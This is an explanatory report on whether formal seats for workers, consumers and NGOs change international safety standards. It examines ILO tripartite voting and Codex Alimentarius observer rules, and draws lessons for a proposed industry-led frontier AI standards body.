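# Do seats for workers, consumers and NGOs change technical safety standards? Evidence from the ILO and Codex, and what it means for frontier AI

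## What a formal seat is, and how to tell whether it changed a standard

A technical safety standard is a written rule about how to make, test or use something without undue harm. It may cap the pesticide residue on a tomato, set out how employers should protect people who handle asbestos, or list the tests a company should run on an AI model before releasing it. Industry experts tend to do much of the drafting because they know the product and their employers pay for their time. Some standards bodies also reserve places for groups outside the regulated industry with a stake in the result, such as workers, consumers or patients. Such a place is a formal seat if the body's own rules guarantee it and state what its holder may do.

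Whether formal seats change standards has become a practical question for AI. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch their own standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). They have not yet decided who may join it or take part, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese summary of reporting by the US outlet The Information.

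Two much older bodies have tried nearly opposite designs. Workers vote on the text of standards at the International Labour Organization (ILO), while consumer and health groups at Codex Alimentarius, the international food-standards body, may speak but not vote. We can use decades of records from both to check claims for and against such seats.

### The ILO, Codex and frontier AI

The ILO, created by the Treaty of Versailles in 1919, is now a United Nations agency with 187 member states. Its standards cover matters such as working hours, child labour and safety at work. Governments, employers' organisations and trade unions all vote on them, an arrangement called the tripartite design. *Who Decides?*, Louis's (2019) study of representation at the ILO, explains that other non-governmental organisations (NGOs) attend only as observers.

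Most ILO standards are either Conventions or Recommendations. A Convention is a treaty that binds only the states that ratify it. Those states cannot opt out of the parts they dislike, because governments, employers and workers have agreed the text as a package, according to UN Today's *How are international labour standards born*. A Recommendation is drafted and adopted in the same way, but states do not ratify it and it is not binding. ITCILO, the ILO's training centre, notes that most current Recommendations fill in the detail of a Convention.

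Codex, which dates from 1963, is a collection of food standards, guidelines and codes of practice. The commission that adopts them works under two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization. Its members are 188 countries and the European Union, and its committees draw on outside scientific advice, according to Codex Alimentarius' *Who we are*. Codex texts are not directly binding, but since 1995 the World Trade Organization's SPS Agreement, which covers food safety and animal and plant health, has made them the international reference for food safety in trade disputes. Food rules that follow Codex are presumed to comply with the agreement, while a country with stricter rules must be ready to justify them scientifically if a trading partner complains.

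Safety standards for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have no comparable history. The three companies' plan grew out of a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a US body that would test the most powerful models before release. The proposed body is based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. According to Stan, the planned body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the large US labs a "cartel" and said the dispute was over who writes the rules and "who gets to participate", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Cohere competes with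 these labs and has its own interest in participating, so "outsiders" can mean smaller firms as well as the public.

### The rights a seat can carry

A formal seat can carry very different rights. The weakest is the right to attend, which at least tells a group what is going on. The rights to speak and to see drafts in advance come next. Seeing drafts early may be worth more than speaking time, because a group that first reads a clause in the meeting room cannot consult a toxicologist about it. The right to propose amendments then lets the group put its own wording before the people who decide, and a vote lets it take part in the decision. The strongest right is the power to block a text by refusing it.

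| Right | Workers and employers at the ILO | Other NGOs at the ILO | NGO observers at Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Speak | Yes | Briefly, within limits set by members | After members, when the chair invites them |
| See drafts | Yes | Yes, as part of access to documents | Yes, before the session |
| Propose amendments | Yes | Only through a member willing to take up the wording | In written comments, with no right to a decision on them |
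| Vote | Yes | No | No |
| Block | Only with allies | No | No |

The Codex column follows the principles on NGO participation that the Codex Alimentarius Commission adopted in 1999 and amended in 2007. Under these principles, observers may circulate their written views to members "without abridgement". Industry associations have the same rights. Codex Alimentarius' *Observers* lists 246 observers, of which 171 are NGOs, a category that includes trade bodies such as the International Special Dietary Foods Industries. Only a little over 20 are consumer associations, according to Codex Alimentarius' *Consumers*. An observer who speaks for consumers, health or another public concern is a public-interest observer. These groups should not be credited with whatever "the NGOs" achieved at Codex, since that label also covers industry.

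The ILO adopts a Convention by a two-thirds majority, so a group needs more than a third of the votes to block one. Workers and employers each have about a quarter, so neither group can do so alone. Where a body decides by consensus, the difference between speaking and blocking is less clear, because a member who keeps objecting can hold up a text without a vote.

Formal rights are also a poor predictor of influence. Louis argues that representation at the ILO is necessary for influence but not sufficient, and that much also depends on money, long service and loyalty to the organisation's customs. The Soviet Union held a reserved government seat on the Governing Body, the ILO's executive committee, but never had matching influence, partly because other members worked to keep Soviet worker and employer representatives from being elected to it. Roy Trotman, a trade unionist from Barbados, chaired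 the workers' group from 2002 to 2011 and became one of the most respected people at the ILO. Groups can also get better access than their own seats provide by joining national delegations. When the ILO adopted its Convention on domestic workers in 2011, about a dozen delegations included people from associations that specialised in domestic work.

### What a seat might change

Arguments about seats often go wrong because one side is talking about the wording of a standard and the other about whether anyone follows it. A seat could change at least four things: the agenda, whether the text is binding, what the text says, and its uptake, which covers ratification, use in national law and compliance.

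The ILO's newest Convention shows that decisions about a standard's place on the agenda, its legal form and its content can be years apart. Convention 193, which the ILO's annual Conference adopted on 12 June 2026, covers people who find work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders and data labellers. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) recounts that the Governing Body, where workers also have seats, put platform work on the Conference's agenda in 2023. In 2025 the Conference chose to pursue a binding text. The adopted Convention gives workers, among other things, the right to ask for a written explanation and a review involving a human when an automated system suspends their account.

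Countries have hardly begun to ratify the Convention, and it binds only those that do. The United States and New Zealand voted against it, and the United Kingdom abstained. A companion Recommendation was meant to give governments practical guidance, but the negotiators ran out of time to finish it.

A seat can help on one of these counts and hurt on another. During the Convention's negotiations, employers and a few governments asked for more flexible, less prescriptive rules. Had they succeeded, the text would have been weaker, but more countries might have ratified it. Judging workers' votes by the wording could therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from judging them by ratifications, and both conclusions would be correct. Codex is different because its texts are not binding on their own. The closest thing to a decision about their legal force is the choice of wording, which a trade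 panel may one day examine closely.

### How to test for influence

A group's own announcement that it won is the easiest evidence to find, but it is weak. When the Conference adopted Convention 193, the general secretary of the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), a global union body, called it "a victory won by platform workers themselves", in ITF's *Historic victory for platform workers*. Consumers International, a federation of consumer groups, "celebrated victory" in 2011 when Codex agreed guidance on labelling genetically modified food after a twenty-year campaign, according to its *Healthy Diets*. Both may be right, but a union that depends on members' dues, or a charity that has campaigned for twenty years, has little reason to say that the text would have passed anyway. Groups also publicise wins more than losses, and a longer campaign leaves more time for other events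 that could have produced the same result.

The same caution applies to claims by the bodies themselves. On its page about consumers, Codex attributes its authority to the active participation of consumer associations, but a body that needs public trust would be expected to say this. Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight, such as a trade association complaining that it lost a clause because of consumer groups, or a union conceding that governments had already decided. Such statements are rare, so this report relies mostly on three other methods.

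One test is to recount the votes without the group. If the result changes, the group was pivotal. Workers' votes were not pivotal to the adoption of Convention 193, which passed by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Each of the 187 member states can send one voting workers' delegate, so workers cast at most 187 of the votes in favour. Without them, at least 219 votes in favour would remain against 8, or 96 per cent. Even if all 36 abstentions had been votes against, support would have been 83 per cent, well above the two-thirds needed.

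The recount changes only who votes, not the text, so it cannot show whether workers' seats affected the Convention's content. Before the vote, workers had spent two rounds negotiating with people who knew workers would have a vote. Without them, the Conference might have voted on a weaker Convention, which might also have passed by 406 to 8. A lopsided result can mean that a group did not matter, or that it got what it wanted before the vote. The ILO also takes most of its decisions by consensus, which leaves no votes to recount. At Codex, observers have no votes to remove, so the method cannot directly measure their influence.

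Recounting a vote without the workers' delegates assumes that they vote as workers rather than following their governments, and research supports this assumption. Koenig-Archibugi's *Nongovernmental voters in international organizations* analysed individual delegates' choices in 159 ILO votes between 1966 and 2006. Workers' delegates from different countries usually voted together more than the government, worker and employer delegates of a single country did. It is therefore reasonable to remove the workers as a bloc, but harder to justify doing the same with employers, who split more often.

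Researchers can also trace a clause by finding who first asked for it and following it through the drafts to the final wording. The ILO's procedure produces good records for this. Before the first discussion, its staff send governments, employers and workers a report on existing law with a questionnaire. The replies shape that discussion. The staff then send out a second report with a draft text for comment before the Conference debates it again. For Codex, researchers can use the written comments that observers circulate. Tracing can catch influence that a recount misses, because it covers what happened before the vote.

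It is hard to tell who caused a change in a standard. Workers' representatives wanted stronger protections in Convention 193, but so did most governments, and Human Rights Watch sent in proposals throughout the drafting. Its account of the negotiations is therefore a participant's, though it does not describe the two camps in a way that makes its own role look better. If a group asked for a clause and the clause survived, that shows only that the group was on the winning side. Showing that the group caused the win takes more evidence, such as a government changing its position after the group intervened, or wording that only the group had proposed.

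Some influence cannot be traced. Final rounds at the ILO often run through the night, and the minutes don't record deals made in the corridor. Delegates told Louis that the organisation was really "quadripartite", with its permanent staff as the fourth party, so a clause that seems to come from a neutral first draft may have begun as a union's suggestion to an official, or as the official's own idea. The final text also doesn't show which clauses a group managed to keep out. And checking only whether a subject appears in the text would miss cases where it stayed in but the obligation was weakened. Under Convention 193, platform workers in an employment relationship must receive at least the minimum wage that applies to them, but for other platform workers, governments should merely consider whether a minimum wage ought to apply.

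The third method is to compare bodies with different designs. If standards are stronger where workers vote than where consumers only speak, the votes may be the reason. Only this method addresses what would happen under other rules, which is what the designer of a new body wants to know. It is also the easiest of the three to get wrong, because seats were not assigned at random.

The governments that gave workers a vote in the ILO in 1919 were emerging from a war that organised labour had helped them fight, and they feared revolution. They had reasons to want better labour protection whether or not workers voted on it, so strong ILO standards could come from the seats or from the political pressure that produced the seats. The ILO and Codex also differ in purpose, since the ILO exists to improve working conditions, while Codex must protect consumers' health and also keep the food trade fair.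 A new AI body that copied the ILO's seats without any of the political will behind them might gain little from them. The bias could equally run the other way. If companies under heavy criticism offered seats to quieten it, seats would accompany weak standards without having caused them.

Comparing groups inside one body removes some of these differences. At the ILO, unions with votes and NGOs without them work on the same Conventions, under the same officials and in the same political climate. Louis reports that NGOs seem to have had considerable influence on the 1999 Convention on the worst forms of child labour and the 2011 Convention on domestic workers, although they did not radically change the balance of power on the latter. But delegates told Louis that NGOs were most useful on issues outside the unions' and employers' main priorities. Observers may do well on such issues because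 the voting groups leave them room, and they might have no influence on wages or strikes.

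## The case for seats with votes: how the ILO's three-way design is meant to work

A group with a lot to lose from a weak standard is unlikely to settle for influence only on the subjects the voting groups leave open. Defenders of the tripartite design think such a group should have a vote, partly because people who do dangerous work know things about it that officials and managers often don't. Roofers, for example, know which safety harness they leave in the van because it slows them down, and a rule drafted without them may require that harness.

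Unions send the ILO a lot of information. In 2014, workers' organisations sent 703 comments to the legal experts who check how countries apply Conventions, while employers' organisations sent 298 (La Hovary, 2015, *A Challenging Ménage à Trois?*). La Hovary also points out that more comments have not necessarily meant better ones.

But sharing knowledge takes only a right to speak, so an observer could explain about the harness too. A vote gives other people a reason to act on the explanation, because a group with votes can back a rival amendment or help defeat the text if it is ignored, while an observer can do little more than complain. The other side therefore has to bargain with the group, which should matter most to groups that cannot match an industry's money or supply of experts.

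The ILO never published an official statement of the principles behind its design, as one of its committees noted in 1956. Governments that feared revolution in 1919 could hardly offer labour a purely consultative role, as La Hovary recounts. Edward Phelan, who usually gets the credit for the design, made the more practical argument that the organisation would get results only if everyone with an interest backed it. Employers got votes too for that reason, so workers at the ILO have always faced an equal number of employer votes.

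### From proposal to final vote

Convention 193, on platform work, took a little over five years from the first formal request to adoption, and workers could act at nearly every stage. A standard normally starts in the Governing Body, where 14 worker members, 14 employer members and 28 government members set the Conference's agenda, usually by consensus. Unions may propose subjects, but Boockmann, in *Decision-Making on ILO Conventions and Recommendations*, reports that in the late 1990s about 80 per cent of proposals came from the Office, the ILO's permanent staff, and nearly all the rest from Governing Body members.

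For platform work, the Governing Body asked in March 2021 for a meeting of experts from all three sides, which took place in October 2022, according to the ILO's *International Labour Conference Guide* (2025). It then put the subject on the Conference's 2025 agenda. After the Office looked for gaps in existing standards, the Governing Body decided in March 2023 that the Conference should discuss a new standard in two separate years. This "double discussion" is the normal procedure. Only five of the Conventions and Recommendations adopted between 1960 and 1997 were discussed in a single year.

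The Office next sends governments its report on existing law and a questionnaire on whether there should be a standard, whether it should be binding, whom it should cover and what it should say. Governments have several months to reply, and since 1987 the rules have required them to consult unions and employers' organisations first. A union can therefore argue for a clause to its own government more than a year before delegates meet in Geneva. The Office summarises the replies in a second report with proposed conclusions, which outline the future text. On platform work, it published the first report in January 2024 and the second in February 2025.

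The Conference then hands the outline to a committee of governments, employers and workers. These committees averaged 148 members between 1974 and 1997, and many members are technical advisers standing in for delegates. The committee usually chooses between a Convention and a Recommendation before going through the text point by point. Any member may propose an amendment. If another member seconds it and the committee cannot agree, the committee votes.

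The right to move amendments may well matter more to workers than their vote on the finished text. An NGO observer with a better definition of "hazard" has to find a member willing to propose it, while the workers' group can propose the wording itself and make everyone else take a position. Opponents such as employers can then try to soften that wording by proposing changes to it, which the committee votes on before the amendment itself.

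Delegates usually settle a good deal by the end of the first discussion. On platform work, delegates at the June 2025 session agreed on the standard's form, basic definitions and scope, according to *ILO adopts global standard on platform work* (2026), a briefing from Ius Laboris, a network of employment law firms.

The Office turns these conclusions into draft articles and sends them out for comment, which again includes consulting unions and employers. It then publishes a revised draft with the replies and its reasons for each change. ETUC's *Examples of Revisions to ILO Draft Standards* (2025), a briefing note from the European Trade Union Confederation, describes changes ranging from small edits to substantive ones. These changes do not bind the Conference, but according to the note, delegates must take them seriously. Boockmann doubts that drafting gives the Office much power over the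 result, because the next committee can amend the text.

A second committee, sometimes with different members, goes through the draft in the same way the following year. Its text then goes to the plenary, the full meeting of delegates, which adopts it clause by clause. Delegates may still propose amendments but rarely press them to a vote. In 74 plenary discussions of committee reports between 1973 and 1997, Boockmann counted only 22 votes other than final votes. The final vote is a record vote, so everyone can see how each delegate voted.

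### The arithmetic of a three-way vote

Each member state may send four delegates to the Conference, who vote individually: two from the government, one from employers and one from workers. Governments have two so that workers and employers together cannot outvote them. To keep governments from tilting the vote by sending only one side, a country's worker delegate may take part but not vote if its employer delegate is missing, and vice versa.

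Adoption takes two-thirds of the yes and no votes, with abstentions left out. Suppose that every state sends a full delegation, everybody votes and all the workers are in favour. Let g be the share of government delegates who vote yes and e the share of employers who vote yes. The text then receives 2g + e + 1 votes out of every four, so it passes when:

(2g + e + 1) / 4 ≥ 2/3, which is the same as g ≥ 5/6 − e/2

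If every employer votes no, e is zero and the text needs 83.3 per cent of government votes, compared with 66.7 per cent in a body made up of governments alone. With 187 member states, that is 312 of the 374 government votes instead of 250.

Giving workers and employers equal blocs of votes can make a standard harder to adopt. If the two blocs voted on opposite sides, they would cancel out under a simple majority. Under a two-thirds rule, a standard needs two yes votes for every no, and the opposing blocs provide only one, so governments have to provide the additional yes votes.

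The result changes quickly once employers stop voting together:

| How employers vote, if all workers vote yes | Share of government votes needed |
|---|---|
| All no | 83.3% |
| Half no, half abstain | 66.7% |
| One-third yes, two-thirds no | 66.7% |
| Half yes, half no | 58.3% |
| All abstain | 50% |
| All yes | 33.3% |

Workers don't have to win over most employers. If a third of employers vote yes, or half of them abstain, the text needs the same share of government votes as it would if only governments voted. If more employers than that vote yes or abstain, it needs less government support.

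Employers who abstain take a different risk. Abstaining lowers the number of government votes needed to adopt a text, but it can also void the vote, because abstentions do not count towards the quorum. The yes and no votes must add up to at least half the delegates attending with a right to vote. If all employers abstain and all workers vote, the vote reaches the quorum as long as half the government delegates take part. Abstaining can therefore block a text only when many governments are indifferent enough not to vote, as in 2005, when a Convention on fishing failed for lack of a quorum after employers abstained.

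Votes are more useful to workers for stopping a text than for passing one. In a body made up only of governments, more than a third of them would have to vote no to stop a standard. At the ILO, if all workers vote no, they need just over one-sixth of government votes to join them, even if every employer votes in favour. Unions have good reason to value this power when they worry that a new Convention might weaken an older one. Employers can use their votes in the same way to block standards that workers want.

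In committees, governments, workers and employers have equal voting weight, however many members each group has. If a committee had 120 government members, 60 workers and 40 employers, each worker's vote would count twice and each employer's three times. This rule began as an internal custom, according to La Hovary, and it strengthens workers and employers because the plenary seldom changes what committees send it.

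Committees decide nearly everything by simple majority. If workers and employers vote as opposed blocs, their votes cancel out and the side with more than half of the government votes wins, just as it would if governments met alone. Workers also gain in committees when employers divide. If everyone votes and a fifth of employers side with a united workers' group, workers need just over 30 per cent of government votes to win. If all employers abstain, a united workers' group needs only one government vote.

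Committees face a stricter voting rule when they are given only a draft Recommendation. Since 1987, they have needed two-thirds of the votes to propose a Convention as well or instead. If all the employers were opposed, workers would need every government vote to make the text binding. Before 1987 a simple majority was enough, and workers narrowly won such a vote in 1983.

### What the votes buy in bargaining

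Voting power alone is a weak case for tripartism if opposed blocs leave the decision to governments in committee and make the final vote harder to win. Most of the case depends on what happens before a vote. Boockmann points out that more than one version of a standard would often get two-thirds in the final vote. For instance, governments might accept either a duty to label dangerous chemicals or a duty to replace them where a safer substitute exists. The committee chooses between such versions by simple majority, and workers hold a third of its votes.

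The gap between the two thresholds gives both sides a reason to compromise. Workers can win an amendment in committee with just over half the governments behind them, but a Convention with only that much government support will fail in the final vote if employers stay united against it. So workers may do better to give up an amendment they could win in return for enough employers voting yes or abstaining. Employers who refuse to compromise may lose every vote in committee and end up with a text they had no part in shaping.

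The ILO takes most decisions by consensus, but in Boockmann's reading the majority rule remains a last resort, so delegates who push too hard know others can outvote them. The employer vice-chair of a 1998 committee on child labour said that deals made in the ILO's corridors and coffee shops often led up to a vote or helped to build a majority. According to the *2024 ILC Report* (2024), an account from the employers' side, the first discussion of a standard on biological hazards nearly came to a vote several times, yet produced a good basis for an instrument employers could accept. Employers have no obvious motive to exaggerate how close they came to being outvoted. Still, the episode shows only that negotiators had a vote in mind, not who gave way because of it.

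Employers can also make threats. In 1998 the Conference abandoned work on a standard for contract labour after opposition that employers called "implacable". La Hovary cites a warning by Francis Maupain, a scholar of the ILO, that the Office may give up certain topics because it expects one group to object. Tripartite bargaining may therefore improve the standards that reach the Conference but also prevent others from reaching it.

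A threat to vote also works only if the group votes together. If the workers' group splits whenever a government pressures its members, nobody has to bargain with it. The best evidence that it holds together is Koenig-Archibugi's voting study, which found that workers were more united across borders than national delegations were, and that employers split more often than workers did.

Workers need this pattern to gain from the arithmetic, and Boockmann's figures for final votes on Conventions between 1960 and 1997 also fit it. Hardly any worker delegates voted against a Convention, while roughly a tenth of the votes employers cast were against. The average employer group was therefore far from the united opposition that raises the share of government votes needed to 83.3 per cent. These figures probably overstate the workers' unity, though, because workers can easily agree on a finished text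 that gives them more protection. Some employers, too, will have voted yes only because earlier bargaining had removed what they most disliked.

The International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC) also helps keep the workers' group united by serving as its secretariat and helping to write its positions. Employers have a similar secretariat in the International Organisation of Employers. Both groups argue in private and normally present a united front in public. Governments have no close equivalent to these secretariats and are more likely to vote by region. Many delegates told Louis that this fragmentation and the faster turnover of government representatives weaken governments in negotiations. The main exception is a group of about thirty industrialised market economies, which meets almost every day during the Conference. The workers' group needs the support of half the governments in committee,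 and winning over a few such groupings is more practical than approaching 187 countries one at a time.

Unions seem to have lobbied employers as well as governments over Convention 193. ITUC-Asia Pacific, the confederation's regional organisation, says that most employers and governments from its region voted for the Convention after difficult negotiations. It credits union campaigning for those votes, but as a union body it may overstate the unions' influence.

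### Whom the unions speak for

The design assumes that workers' delegates speak for workers. Critics say they speak for union members, a minority with steadier jobs than most. Development and Cooperation's *A reform agenda for the ILO* argues that unions normally represent only workers in formal jobs, while in India about 90 per cent of employment is in the informal sector, meaning work largely outside legal protection. The ILO put informal employment at 58 per cent of the world's total in 2024, or more than two billion people. The share ranged from 13 per cent in high-income countries to nearly 90 per cent in low-income ones.

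The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled in 1922 that the workers' delegate represents all the workers of the country, but this legal status doesn't ensure that the delegate knows what those workers want. The ILO's Constitution requires governments to choose delegates in agreement with the most representative organisations, though national union confederations may not have much control over their own member unions. The Conference can reject a delegate by a two-thirds vote, but as of 2015 it had rejected only the workers' delegate of Myanmar (La Hovary 2015).

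State control is a more serious problem than low membership. Under communist rule, and in many newly independent countries after decolonisation, governments controlled the organisations that sent worker and employer delegates. The ILO admitted them anyway, because insisting on independence would have excluded a large part of the world. Koenig-Archibugi found that delegations from democratic countries were less cohesive than others, after allowing for other political and economic factors. Boockmann found that no government, employer or worker delegate from an Eastern bloc country voted against a Convention between 1960 and 1989. Where the state runs the unions, the workers' vote may be a third government vote. The ILO introduced secret ballots in the late 1970s to protect delegates from this sort of pressure, but does not allow them for decisions that need a two-thirds majority, including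 the adoption of a standard.

Defenders of the unions reasonably reply that standards unions helped to negotiate often cover people who don't belong to one. Convention 193, as quoted in The Express Tribune's *World's first gig economy treaty adopted at ILO* (2026), applies to all digital platform workers, "whether they are in the formal or informal economy". The ITUC also has members that organise informal workers, such as India's Self-Employed Women's Association. La Hovary's own view is that full representation of either labour or capital was never realistic. On this account, unions and employers' organisations represent a real conflict of interests, and their agreements reach well beyond their own members.

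Other parts of the unions' record are less favourable. La Hovary notes that employers, rather than unions, initiated ILO discussions in 2012 on bringing informal work into the formal economy, arguably the subject that matters most to unorganised workers. Unions have also joined employers in resisting a larger role for other groups. Cooperatives complained of exclusion as early as 1919. In 2002, after the ILO's head proposed closer links with civil society, unions and employers jointly sponsored a resolution that the Office should consult them on which civil-society organisations it worked with. By 2013 the workers' group said it was open to new ideas about NGOs, on conditions it did not specify.

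Unions and employers have an interest in keeping their monopoly, but Louis also describes their fear that bringing in more NGOs could make forms of work that harm workers permanent. A union, which has a vote, may want to turn street vendors into employees with contracts, while an association of vendors, which has no vote, may want the right to go on selling without police harassment. Both can sincerely claim to be on the vendors' side.

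Giving NGOs that vote would raise the same problem. La Hovary notes that NGOs are not necessarily representative or independent, that some do not last long, that their presence might favour certain parts of the world, and that someone would have to choose among them. A union at least has members who pay dues and, in many countries, elect its leaders.

How much the objection matters depends on the standard. A leaking chemical tank poisons agency cleaners as well as union members, so on many questions of physical safety a union that looks after its own members will protect others too. The interests of union members and other workers are more likely to diverge over who counts as an employee, or over a rule whose cost might push small firms to hire informally. On those questions, the workers' bloc may vote unanimously for something most workers don't want.

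## The case for seats without votes: how observers are meant to influence Codex

Only Codex members, which are countries and the European Union, can vote, so Codex doesn't have to decide whose vote speaks for the public. Defenders of this rule argue that someone has to answer for a food standard. A government that backs a bad one may have to explain itself to parliament or may lose an election, whereas citizens can't vote out a consumer federation or a trade association.

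In practice, few voters follow Codex closely enough to hold anyone to account. Responding to a review of Codex, the International Co-operative Alliance, a federation of co-operatives, regretted that for many consumers Codex's work was "far removed from their daily lives" (Codex Alimentarius Commission, *Joint FAO/WHO Evaluation of the Codex Alimentarius*, 2003).

A better argument for withholding votes from observers is that giving every NGO a vote could leave consumers worse off. Codex has almost as many NGO observers as member countries, and only about one in eight of those observers is a consumer association. Most of the new votes would go to other groups, including many trade associations. Codex could copy the ILO and give each constituency a fixed bloc of votes, but then someone would have to decide how large each bloc should be.

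Observers therefore have to persuade governments. They can give delegates facts they lack or warn them that a rule will anger the public. They can also look for a delegation willing to take up their wording, which is especially useful because Codex tries to decide by consensus. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's rules of procedure allow members to vote on a standard, by simple majority, only after efforts to reach consensus have failed. Committee chairs are supposed to reconcile members' objections before they declare a consensus. They do not have to do the same for observers' objections, but once one government adopts an observer's objection, the chair has to deal with it.

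### Eight steps to a standard

A new standard, such as one on allergen labelling, normally passes through eight steps within five years. The table is based on the procedure in FAO and WHO's *Codex Alimentarius Commission Procedural Manual* (2023).

| Step | What happens | What NGO observers may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Commission agrees to start work | Speak if the chair invites them, but not propose the work |
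| 2 | The secretariat arranges a first draft | Usually nothing |
| 3 | The secretariat sends the draft out for comment | Comment in writing |
| 4 | A committee considers the comments and revises the text | Speak if invited and join working groups |
| 5 | The Commission decides whether to adopt it as a draft standard | Speak if invited |
| 6 | The secretariat sends the draft standard out for comment | Comment in writing |
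| 7 | The committee revises it again | Speak if invited and join working groups |
| 8 | The Commission decides whether to adopt the final standard | Propose amendments in writing and speak if invited |

For milk products and individual cheeses, the secretariat circulates the recommendations of the International Dairy Federation, a dairy-sector body with observer status, at Step 2. No consumer group has a comparable role in the procedure.

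Observers probably have their best chance of influencing a standard at Steps 4 and 7, when it is in committee. *Why would international administrative activity be any less legitimate?*, a study of Codex, explains that committees have dealt with all the controversial issues by the time a standard reaches the Commission, so very little remains to discuss. An observer who can afford only one trip should therefore choose the committee. It should also send its comments early. According to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Information for delegates*, some papers are available only in their original language and may not get full consideration, because other delegations lack the time or expertise to study them.

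Observers can take part even earlier by joining working groups, where they may participate in all activities unless the committee's members decide otherwise. In 2025, Singapore and China asked the committee on food additives to develop safety guidelines for the liquids in which companies grow meat from animal cells. The committee postponed its decision to 2026 and set up a working group to refine the proposal. GFI, an NGO that promotes alternatives to conventional meat, joined the group, according to GFI's *Our role in contributing to Codex standards for alternative proteins*. This let GFI comment on the proposal before Step 1, though it had needed governments to put the proposal forward.

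Observers have less access to decisions about what Codex works on. Only members may ask for an item on the Commission's agenda. The Executive Committee, a small group of officers and regional representatives, reviews proposals for new standards, as well as drafts before Steps 5 and 8. It can also recommend cancelling work under way. According to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Who can attend Codex meetings?*, observers may generally attend Codex meetings, but not the Executive Committee's. At the ILO, by contrast, workers sit on the body that sets the agenda.

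The Commission can also shorten the procedure by skipping Steps 6 and 7 if a committee recommends it and two-thirds of the votes cast are in favour. Observers then lose their second round of written comments and their second committee debate. They cannot vote against the shortcut or ask for a roll-call vote to show which governments supported it.

Observers also cannot insist on a public record of what they said. In 1985 a lawyer for the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) told the Codex Alimentarius Commission that observers had no right to have their views included in its report, although practice was more flexible for regional groupings of states. The current rules still give only government delegations the right to have their opposition to a committee's decision recorded. Anyone who traces a clause through the official reports may therefore miss an observer's contribution.

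### The scientists who assess the risk first

Scientists normally assess how dangerous a chemical is before committees negotiate a limit on it. FAO and the World Health Organization (WHO) run several expert bodies that do this. The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) covers additives and residues of veterinary drugs, among other things, and a separate joint meeting covers pesticides. JECFA has no seats for consumers, farmers or manufacturers, because its members serve as individual experts.

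Suppose JECFA concludes that people can safely consume 0.01 milligrams of a cattle drug per kilogram of body weight each day, a figure called the acceptable daily intake. A 60-kilogram adult could then consume 0.6 milligrams a day. If that person ate 300 grams of beef a day and got the drug from no other food, the beef could safely contain up to 2 milligrams per kilogram. A real assessment would cover other foods too.

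JECFA also recommends a limit, which the secretariat circulates at Step 2. Codex's definition allows a residue limit below the safe maximum if good veterinary practice leaves less of the drug in the meat and laboratories can measure the lower amount. A consumer group that wants a limit of 0.5 milligrams can therefore argue, without disputing the toxicology, that careful farmers already meet it.

Codex rules call for a "functional separation" between assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it. It makes sense to keep interest groups out of the assessment, since a drug doesn't become safer when farmers and consumers compromise on a number. But the separation also means that observers join the negotiations after experts have made what may be the most important judgement. To change that judgement, observers need better data rather than wider support.

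The rules also limit what observers can usefully argue. Besides science, Codex may consider "other legitimate factors", but these must bear on consumers' health or fair trade and be acceptable to countries worldwide. An objection to the treatment of farm animals would be hard to fit into these categories. Consumers International complained in 2003 that the review of Codex had largely dismissed such "broader consumer concerns".

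Consumers International also worried about the review's suggestion to consider whether companies should fund assessments of their own chemicals, with safeguards to stop them from influencing the results. It doubted that the safeguards would work and warned that industry funding would damage public trust in Codex. A food company would have reason to take the warning seriously too, because a Codex standard is less useful in trade if importing countries don't trust it.

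### Who gets in

An NGO that already has formal relations with FAO or WHO can become a Codex observer on request. Other NGOs must work on subjects that Codex covers and have existed for at least three years. They need a permanent governing body and secretariat, and their members must have a vote or some other say in their policies. They should normally have members and activities in at least three countries.

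Applicants must also disclose where their money comes from. The Codex secretariat checks the application, the Executive Committee advises on it, and the heads of FAO and WHO decide. If they refuse, the applicant receives written reasons and must normally wait two years before reapplying. Observers that neither attend a meeting nor send written comments for four years can lose their status.

These rules require a group to be well organised and relevant, but they don't reserve places for consumers or cap the number of trade associations. To limit duplication, a group normally cannot get its own place at a meeting where a larger organisation it belongs to will represent it. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Procedural Manual 31st Edition* (2026) clarifies that this applies to all NGO observers, including those with formal relations with FAO or WHO. Still, an industry with separate federations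 for milk, fruit juice and soft drinks can have a place for each.

Besides the 171 NGOs, Codex Alimentarius lists 59 intergovernmental organisations and 16 UN bodies as observers, but it gives no separate figure for industry. Excluding consumer associations leaves at most 150 NGOs, or 88 per cent of them. This is an upper limit on industry's share, because the remaining NGOs also include health groups and scientific societies.

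The number of observers also doesn't show who takes part. Eight international organisations sent comments on the 2003 review. Three represented the dairy, fruit juice and soft drinks industries, and one was Consumers International. This was only one consultation, about procedure rather than a food standard, but industry was clearly willing to spend time on it.

### Information in return for access

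*NGO Influence in International Organizations* (Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues, 2015) offers a theory of how groups without votes can influence decisions. International organisations often don't know what a policy would do, how people would react to it or whether countries are complying. NGOs collect this kind of information and want access to decision-makers, so officials give them access in exchange for it.

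Officials and NGOs both know that NGOs choose facts that help their cause. Officials try to screen out unreliable groups, but checking everything would take too many resources, so they accept some bias. In this theory, the NGOs' influence is the difference between the resulting policy and the one officials would have chosen without them.

Under Codex's rules, NGOs similarly take part so that the Commission can get their "expert information, advice and assistance", and so that groups representing important sections of public opinion can express their members' views.

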